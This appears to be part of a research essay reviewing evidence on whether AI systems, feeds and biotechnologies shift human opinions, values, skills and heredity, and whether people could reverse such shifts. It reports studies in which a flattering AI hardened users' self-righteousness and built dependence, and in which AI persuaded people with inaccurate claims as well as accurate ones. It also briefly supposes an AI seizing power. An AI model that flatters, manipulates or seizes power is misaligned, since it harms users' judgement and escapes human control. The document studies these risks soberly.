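Unlike transcripts, experiments can show what people would have believed without the assistant, because researchers decide at random who talks to it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

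The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the unpolitical chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters did worse than the AI even though they included four world champions, chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In another of the experiments, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved people 6.9 points.

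The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

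The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers followed up with 2,782 people from the first three experiments, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

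A shift of nearly two points that lasts ten months is large for a 15-minute conversation, and people may have many such conversations. But nobody has tested whether the effects add up, and they could cancel out for someone who hears from AI systems on both sides of a question.

These experiments are strong evidence for the influence claim, but only for opinions. A person can change her mind about a policy because she has learned a new fact, or thinks she has, while caring about the same things as before. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, described at the beginning, came closer to testing values because it measured moral judgements, but it followed people for only 14 days. In both cases the researchers chose what the AI argued for, so the results don't test the direction claim. Hackenburg and colleagues worry more that power could become concentrated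 among those who can afford the most persuasive systems, or the companies that build them and decide which positions they argue for.

### Writing with an assistant

People may not expect a writing assistant to persuade them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey immediately afterwards. The survey is stronger evidence of a change in opinion, since a hurried writer might accept a suggestion without believing it.

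In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them of the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. Both studies measured attitudes within minutes of the writing, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

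Assistants can also make different people's writing more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be better, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

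People's writing can become more alike without their thinking becoming more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone with essays they wrote with a language model. Essays written with a model trained on human feedback were less varied, mainly because of the sentences the model contributed. The parts people wrote themselves varied as much as when they wrote alone.

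In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha studied 118 people in India and the United States and found that AI suggestions pulled Indian participants towards Western ways of writing. This supports Sahoo's concern about non-Western cultures, for which he gave no measurements. The shift also has a definite direction, towards whatever is common in the model's training data, though it is less clear how any company or AI system gains from it.

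### Loss of skill

The best-known study of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they still examined without it.

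A fall of six percentage points would be serious if reliance on AI caused it. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, and the later examinations that *did* use AI also found growths in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than the earlier ones. That smaller difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the later patients had fewer growths or that the doctors had become busier, in which case reliance on AI did not cause all of the six-point fall.

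Trials with students and programmers give firmer evidence about learning. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam where no one had a chatbot. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, helped even more during practice and largely removed the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

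The students and programmers failed to gain a skill, while the doctors may have lost one. Neither outcome is a change in values, and whether it disempowers anyone depends on what the skill was for, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of navigating by the stars. A doctor who misses growths whenever the software is unavailable cannot do what she most wants to do for her patients.

Lost skill could favour the technological system, because a person who can no longer do the work alone has a stronger reason to keep paying for help. None of these studies measured whether people who learned less went on to use AI more. In the Turkish trial, changing how the chatbot answered removed most of the harm, which suggests that the harm is avoidable.

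### Companions and advice

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They decided at random whether each person would type or talk to it, and whether the conversations would be personal. People who used it most were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to spend on it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

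In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, a study of 3,532 people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an AI companion's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. Versions that did so moderately were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. But a month of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

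A trial of personal advice had a similar result. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and three quarters of this group later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversations, the group was neither better nor worse off than people who had chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies.

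Some results are more favourable. De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that loneliness also fell over a week of daily use. This is a real benefit, but the study doesn't show how companions affect someone's wish for human company over several years. The woman in the earlier example lost hers over ten years, and no trial has lasted nearly that long.

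Research on flattery provides the closest thing to experimental evidence for the direction claim. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI more highly and were more willing to use it again, which would suit a company that wants repeat customers. But the experiments measured people's intentions, and did so shortly after the conversation. The direction claim also requires the change in the person to favour the system, and the experiments did not show that becoming more self-righteous makes someone a better customer.

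### Social media feeds

Feeds have influenced far more people, for far longer, than chatbots have. In the newest study, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues examined whether feeds match their users' values, without altering the feeds. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and had the users complete a questionnaire about their values. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los valores de ciertos usuarios* (2026) reports that the accounts people chose to follow tended to express values like their own, with a correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation and −1 a perfect mismatch). For the posts that X's algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

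The researchers' explanation is that people often reply to posts that anger them, and that X counted a reply as up to 27 times as informative as a like. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. If each counted 27 times and every other interaction once, replies would still supply about two thirds of the total weight:

(6.8 × 27) / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) ≈ 0.66.

Epstein stresses that the study was purely observational (Mint, *Not impressed with a political post on X?*). X's former head of product says the company has since changed how it treats replies and greatly reduced such content (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

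This is good evidence that a built-in target can make a system depart from what its users say they value. It is not evidence of value drift, and in one respect it suggests the opposite. A feed that gets replies by offending people's values gets more of them if people keep those values, because someone who adopted the offending view would have less reason to argue.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest experiment on altered feeds. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Five groups got feeds that favoured, for instance, constructive posts or reliable news, and a sixth kept the ordinary feeds. Taken together, the new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations (a measure of how much people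 ordinarily differ from one another). On a 100-degree scale of how warmly people feel towards each party, the gap between their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, and it was only just statistically significant. All five new feeds moved hostility in the same direction, though, which makes a chance result less likely. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so changing the whole feed might have a larger effect. The new feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 20 seconds a day. X's own ranking therefore didn't maximise the time people spent there, so we should be cautious about assuming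 that a feed's effects on people must benefit the company that runs it.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users in 2023 to spend seven weeks on one of two feed settings that X offered. One was the algorithmic feed, and the other was a chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Among users who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their support for a party and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

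Switching the algorithm *off* had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, often those of conservative activists, which they keep following after it is switched off. However, only about 1,200 people had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may also differ from the majority who had not.

It is hard to see how the shift in opinions served the technological system. The algorithm increased people's use of X, but nothing in the experiment suggests that conservative opinions made them better users. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it, so the shift may not reflect his interests either.

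A shorter experiment had a clearer effect on hostility. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*). After ten days with fewer hostile political posts, people's feelings towards the other party had improved by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale (Stray and colleagues).

Researchers working with Meta found no comparable effect when they altered Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. They tested chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts and feeds with fewer posts from like-minded sources. All three changed what people saw, and some reduced the time people spent on the platforms, but none had a detectable effect on polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports this result for the last two. The trials had tens of thousands of participants and ran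 for about three months, so large effects over that period are unlikely. However, they removed features from people who had used them for years, and if Gauthier and colleagues are right, removing features is less likely to show an effect than adding them.

All these trials compare individuals who live in the same society and read posts by the same people. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that they therefore miss a second effect. People learn which messages ranking rewards and adjust what they post, which changes the supply of information for everybody, including people with chronological feeds. This is the kind of cultural selection that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An experiment on individuals would not detect this effect, even if it were large, because both groups would be exposed to it. But a null result would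 still not be evidence of harm. To test for such an effect, researchers would have to alter feeds for whole towns or countries and compare what people there wrote.

### Opinions, values and the direction of change

| Study | People and duration | Influence | Direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations, one week | Likely in a few cases; no comparison group | Users liked risky conversations; little effect on the preference model | Some users expressed regret |
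| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 people, up to 10 months | Yes, on opinions; mostly faded | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 people, one session | Yes, on opinions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Doshi and Hauser | 293 writers, one session | Yes, on writing | Not tested | Better stories, less variety |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors, six months | Possible, on skill | Not tested | Fewer growths found; cause uncertain |
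| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students, a school term | Yes, on learning | Not tested | Worse exam results; mostly avoidable |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Unclear; heavy use was not random | Not tested | Heavy users lonelier; cause uncertain |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 people, two to three weeks | Yes, on reported behaviour | Not tested | None found in well-being |
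| Cheng and colleagues | 1,604 people, one session | Yes, on judgement | Partial: flattery also made people more willing to use the AI again | Less willing to repair relationships |
| Epstein and colleagues | 715 people, observational | Not tested | Partial: feed followed replies over stated values | Not tested |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, six months | Very small, on hostility | Mixed effects on time spent | None found in well-being |
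| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, seven weeks | Yes when switched on; none when switched off | No clear benefit from the change in opinions | None found in well-being |
| Meta experiments | Tens of thousands, about three months | None found on polarisation | Not tested | Not tested |

Researchers have repeatedly shown that AI and ranked feeds can shift opinions, but not that they cause lasting changes in values. The closest evidence is that moral judgements stayed changed for two weeks and opinions about policies stayed slightly changed for ten months. Outside the simulations in the previous section, no one has shown that these changes favour the system that causes them. The findings on flattery and angry replies show only that a system can benefit from how people already react.

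A study of lasting value change would have to run for years and measure people's general principles as well as their views on particular subjects. Researchers could give one group an AI companion trained to keep them subscribed, a second group the same companion without that training, and a third group no companion. Participants would say beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would hate. After a few years, the first two groups would stop using their companions for some months so that the researchers could see which changes remained.

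Comparing the first two groups would test the direction claim. If training for subscriptions made people care less about friendship, and those who cared less stayed subscribed longer, the change would favour the company. The participants' earlier statements would show whether it was also value drift. Interviews and records of their health and friendships would help researchers judge whether it was a loss, though someone would still have to decide how much each mattered.

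Such a study would need many people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. An effect of 0.1 would require about 1,600 people per group, and one as small as Stray and colleagues found would require about 22,000. (They managed with fewer partly because they measured the same people before and after.) Few universities could afford this for several years. Companies that run chatbots already test different versions on far larger numbers of users, but they usually stop after weeks and count how often people come back.

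## Evidence on human bodies and heredity

A chatbot can change someone's opinion in 15 minutes, but the effect mostly fades. Inherited changes can last for many generations, but they usually take far longer to spread. No one chooses the direction of natural selection, whereas parents who use embryo selection or gene editing choose from what companies offer and governments allow. Brain implants alter a living person but are not passed on to children.

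### Natural selection

The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose that a trait has a heritability (*h*²) of 0.3, and that parents are on average 0.1 standard deviations above the population mean, counting each parent once for every child. The change per generation is then

*R* = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations.

A change of one standard deviation, which would bring the average person level with roughly today's top sixth, would take about 33 generations, or 900 years. The pressure would have to keep the same direction all that time, which is hard to imagine when technologies change every few years.

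Augustine Kong and colleagues measured a change of about this speed in *Selection against Variants in the Genome Associated with Educational Attainment* (2017). They calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People whose scores predicted more schooling, which a modern economy rewards, had fewer children and had them later. This selection lowered the average score by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade. At that rate it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation, though the researchers think the full genetic component may be falling two or three times as fast. Icelanders nevertheless came to spend many more years in education over the same period.

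Lactase persistence shows that a new way of life can change human genes. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, but about two thirds of people largely stop producing it after childhood. Most of those who continue to produce it as adults descend from populations that kept herds for thousands of years. Different mutations cause the trait in northern Europe and East Africa, which suggests that selection favoured it more than once.

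In *Dairying, Diseases and the Evolution of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (2022), Richard Evershed and colleagues compared traces of milk fat on ancient pottery with DNA from prehistoric people. Europeans were using milk by about 7000 BC, but lactase persistence became common only around 1000 BC. Signs of famine and disease explained its spread better than the amount of milk people used, which was a poor predictor. This is perhaps because milk can cause diarrhoea in people without the trait, which is a nuisance when they are healthy but may kill them when they are starving.

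Herders had meanwhile made milk easier to digest by turning it into cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose. The genes for digesting lactose in adulthood spread because their carriers had more surviving children, regardless of the effect on dairying. To change human genes in the same way, AI would have to affect who had more children, as in Rainey's account of joint human–AI evolution.

### Choosing among embryos

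In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and clinics have long tested them for diseases caused by a single gene. Companies now also give each embryo polygenic scores for common diseases and for traits such as height. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for a trait, their child's expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is approximately

gain = *i*ₙ × √(*R*²/2),

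where *i*ₙ is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and *R*² is the share of the trait's variation that the score predicts. (This *R*² has nothing to do with the *R* in the breeder's equation.) The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same parents have only about half the genetic variation of the whole population. With ten embryos, *i*ₙ is about 1.54, so a score that predicts 10% of the variation gives

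1.54 × √0.05 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations,

or about 5 IQ points. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that every embryo could become a healthy baby. In practice the best-scoring embryo may fail to implant, and many couples have far fewer than ten.

If 2% of births used this method, the population mean would move by 0.02 × 0.34, or about 0.007 standard deviations, in one generation. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take nearly 4,000 years. If every birth used it, the mean would move by 0.34 standard deviations in the first generation, more than ten times as far as in the example of natural selection, but every couple would need IVF.

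Nucleus Genomics, an American company, offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes a competitor, Herasight, that screens for height, longevity and IQ.

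In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a gain of 14 IQ points from embryo selection. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one gains half as much, about 7 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3 points for ten embryos. The estimates differ mainly because of how much each score predicts. Nucleus claims its score accounts for 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, which does give about 7 points in the formula for expected gain. The 2019 estimate implies only 3 or 4%.

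The higher figure, 19%, warrants caution because Nucleus adjusted it for the unreliability of the ability test and checked the score only on people of European ancestry. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that polygenic scores partly reflect where people live and their social circumstances. Nucleus's comparison of siblings removes much of this influence, because siblings usually grow up together. But a score can raise the average result by several points and still usually fail to identify the cleverest embryo. The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could do this accurately, and the company said it would appeal.

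In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the data come from models rather than births. The first child known to be born after such screening arrived in 2020, so researchers cannot yet check many predictions against adult outcomes. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, still expects the use of screening to grow because parents want desirable traits. He suggests that governments consider banning the practice, with a possible later exception for serious adult-onset diseases.

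Parents choose which traits to select for, but only from those that companies score. Nucleus's "IQ" score predicts performance on a two-minute, thirteen-question reasoning test given to volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health study. If parents came to think of intelligence as whatever this score predicts, that would be an example of Winner's reverse adaptation.

### Editing genes that children inherit

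Gene editing could in principle change a trait faster than embryo selection, because it can introduce a variant that neither parent has, while selection can choose only among combinations of the parents' genes.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, which he had tried to make resistant to HIV. He went to prison for three years. His tool, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA, which can delete or rearrange parts of a chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes single letters of the genetic code and cuts only one strand. *Article Watch, August 2026* (2026) summarises a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which Jerabek and colleagues used base editing on human embryos in the laboratory. They efficiently edited genes that affect cholesterol and a form of haemoglobin, without damaging chromosomes.

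At least two American start-ups hope to edit embryos that would become children. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that one of them, Origin Genomics in New York, tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Another, Preventive, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026).

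NPR also interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin and donated three embryos. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes bowel growths, which can become cancerous. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. On average, half of her embryos should be free of the mutation, and clinics can already identify them. But the couple have found only one healthy embryo so far, and the resulting pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Safe editing would give them more embryos to use.

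Such a pregnancy would be illegal in the United States, where Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for one. A 2020 survey of laws worldwide by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it. The organisers of an international scientific summit called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" in 2023, and three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium in 2025. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan think that ways of reversing an edit would weaken the case for a ban. Descendants would then have some say in what they inherited, if the reversal was safe and available to them.

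Correcting rare mutations would matter greatly to families like the Ezras but would barely change any population average. Using gene editing to raise intelligence would be much harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Polygenic scores often rely on markers that only lie near the causal variants, so someone editing a genome would not know which DNA letters to change.

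Some backers want to go further than preventing disease. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports on a conference in Berkeley where around 100 people discussed human reproduction, with clear interest in engineering smarter and stronger people. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, says she only wants to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, doubts that companies in this field are honest about their aims.

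### Implants and stimulators in the brain

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes an implant that turns brain signals into computer commands. Musk predicted that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026, but the company had 21 trial participants at the end of January that year, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech problems or loss of vision, and none for healthy people.

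By Neuralink's own figures, the best users of its brain implants convey information roughly as fast as people who use a mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), compiled from the company's announcements, says that an able-bodied person with a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached this range and one has exceeded it. In this case the machine does much of the adapting. Neuralink uses 50,000 hours of recordings to fit its software to each person's brain, according to The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

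In late 2026 Neuralink linked one participant's implant to Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies. According to Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), the participant can tell Grok to do tasks on a computer, and he phoned his wife in a synthetic voice. This gives him more of what Bales calls power to do things, though he depends on a company for it. Neuralink has not published detailed figures on how reliably the link works.

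Deep brain stimulation is a better test of whether a device can alter someone's character, because it sends current into the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some patients have become hypersexual and others apathetic. It is harder to say how often this happens, because there is much more ethical commentary than measurement. Of the 77 papers that *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed, 65 were commentaries or other opinion pieces, and only two contained original quantitative data.

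In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) tested whether the treatment changed patients in ways that were unwanted by their own earlier standards. Before surgery, they asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and a relative or friend rated these characteristics before the operation and twice in the following year. Among the 49 patients who completed the study, the average ratings rose. Twenty-three patients reported a substantial gain in at least one characteristic, and four reported a substantial loss. The ratings by relatives and friends followed a similar pattern.

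The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that stimulation caused the gains. Other researchers reported less reassuring results in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*. Before surgery, patients and their caregivers described the patients' personalities similarly. Afterwards, the caregivers reported more apathy and less self-restraint, while the patients noticed little change in themselves. The device may not be the cause, because Parkinson's disease can also produce such symptoms and doctors often reduce medication after the operation.

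*Sense of Agency and Its Disturbances* (Di Luzio, Moccia and colleagues, 2024) defines sense of agency as a person's feeling that her actions are her own and that she can influence events through them. Researchers often measure it indirectly, by asking people to judge the time between an action and its result. People tend to judge that time as shorter when they acted voluntarily.

For an earlier study, *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), Merner and colleagues interviewed 52 patients with Parkinson's disease. After surgery, the patients felt more in control of their lives but wanted less control over the stimulator. It seems people can leave a device to their doctors and feel freer, at least when it relieves symptoms that had restricted them. But people can feel more in control than they are, and stimulators that adjust themselves could widen that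 gap. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised possible effects on personality or identity. One worried that people might change someone's personality through such a device, accidentally or maliciously.

### Competition and pressure to enhance

Enhancement could become compulsory in practice without any law requiring it. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-testing company, has said that people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). But because MIT has a limited number of places, if every applicant's parents used the test, their children would on average be no more likely to get in than before. Any child whose parents then refused would be at a disadvantage. Each couple would therefore have a reason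 to use the test, even if they all preferred that nobody did. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of putting this kind of pressure on parents.

The argument is strongest for advantages that depend on rank, such as admission to a particular university. It is weaker for health, because a child who avoids diabetes benefits even if everyone else avoids it too. Intelligence brings both kinds of benefit.

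Defenders of reproductive choice reply that nobody forces parents to do anything. John Robertson argued in *Children of Choice* (1994) that people should be free to make decisions about having children unless those decisions cause substantial harm. Nucleus Genomics' *Nucleus Upgrades Preview, The First True Glimpse of Your Future Child* (2026) also presents the company's products as a matter of reproductive choice. This is a good answer to the charge that companies or governments would dictate what children are like, but it does not remove the pressure in the MIT example, where every couple chooses freely.

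Regulation could remove that pressure by restraining everyone at once, as rules against doping do in sport. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that its regulator has approved. Such rules work less well across borders. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that some British patients had sent their embryos' genetic data to Herasight in the United States for scoring. R. Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist, told NPR that she fears people will travel abroad for gene editing.

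A choice can also become almost universal without much competition. Denmark has offered screening for Down's syndrome to all pregnant women since 2004. Nearly all of them accept it, and more than 95% of those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. No law requires either decision, and parents are not competing for something like a university place. Parents' choices may therefore depend as much on what doctors routinely offer and what other parents do as on competition.

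Competition from AI would give employers little reason to wait for enhanced children. An embryo that parents choose in 2026 will not become a worker until the 2040s, whereas a firm can buy better software this year. If organisations wanted to alter people, as Kaczynski expected, they would gain little from embryo selection. An implant that made healthy adults better at their jobs would be more useful, but none exists yet.

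### Whether biology is changing to suit the system

No evidence so far shows human biology being redirected to suit a technological system rather than the wishes of parents, patients or firms. The nearest thing is what some promoters say about AI. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, launched the company's new intelligence score by writing, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." Vance's *The Merge* describes an idea in Silicon Valley that human and artificial intelligence will become one. Musk has long presented implants as a way for people to keep up with AI.

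These statements show that some people want to change human bodies because of AI, and that others think the idea will sell. But the first Neuralink patient, Noland Arbaugh, mainly wanted to do things that paralysis had prevented, such as playing video games, though he also liked the idea of becoming a cyborg.

Parents and employers both value intelligence and health, so the traits people choose cannot by themselves show whose interests are shaping heredity. A change that served organisations but harmed the person who had it would be a clearer sign. If companies began to sell a genetic score for tolerating monotonous work, and parents selected for that trait because employers would hire nobody without it, heredity would be starting to follow organisations' needs rather than parents' wishes for their children.

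## Whether people would notice and could change course

A genetic score for tolerating monotonous work would be easy to notice, because a company would have to advertise it, and a government could then ban it. Nobody announces slow changes in habits and values, and writers disagree about whether people would notice these changes in time to reverse them.

Davidson is fairly optimistic that people would notice a gradual loss of influence and could change course. They would have years to study it as it happened, with better AI to help them than researchers have today. By contrast, if an AI system seized power, or a small group used AI to stage a coup, people might discover the danger too late, and their opponent would try to stop them from responding. In the gradual case, only a few governments and companies would have to agree on a response, and if everyone stood to lose everything, everyone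 would have a strong reason to act. Davidson therefore thinks much of the work on this problem can wait.

Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because each step towards relying on AI benefits the person or firm that takes it, and those who abstain fall behind. The people who would have to object are also changing, which is the reflexivity problem. In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud adds that noticing may not be enough. He expects every politician to promise that AI will not take voters' jobs, but expects competition to leave them no effective way to keep the promise. Voters would then elect someone who promised it more firmly but could not keep it either.

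Duvenaud's voters know what is happening and object to it, but they fail anyway. Changing course therefore has at least four conditions:

1. *Detection.* People find out that the change is happening.
2. *Motivation.* Enough of them want to reverse it.
3. *Coordination.* They can act together, so that those who hold back do not simply lose to those who carry on.
4. *Remaining power.* They can still make firms, governments and machines do what they decide.

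They also have to act in time. In rough terms, they succeed only if

*d* + *m* + *c* < *p*,

where *d*, *m* and *c* are the years they take to detect the change, decide to reverse it and organise, and *p* is the number of years for which they keep the power to do so. A slower change increases *p*, as Davidson says. But it can also increase *d*, because each year's change is smaller and harder to tell from ordinary variation. David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

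### Leaded petrol and smoking

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive, and newspapers reported it at once. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States set its first national limits on lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after those warnings, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

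People took so long to detect the problem with lead partly because the industry paid for most of the research, and partly because hardly anyone had escaped exposure. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that doctors were mistaking common levels of lead in the body for natural ones. Old ice from Greenland later gave him a record of how much lead the air had contained before industry. Once governments acted, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell quickly, by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly but not only because of the change in petrol.

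Lead damaged the minds of the people who had to respond to it. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had cost the average American alive in 2015 about 2.6 IQ points. But lead did not make anyone want lead, so people who learned of the harm had no difficulty objecting to it.

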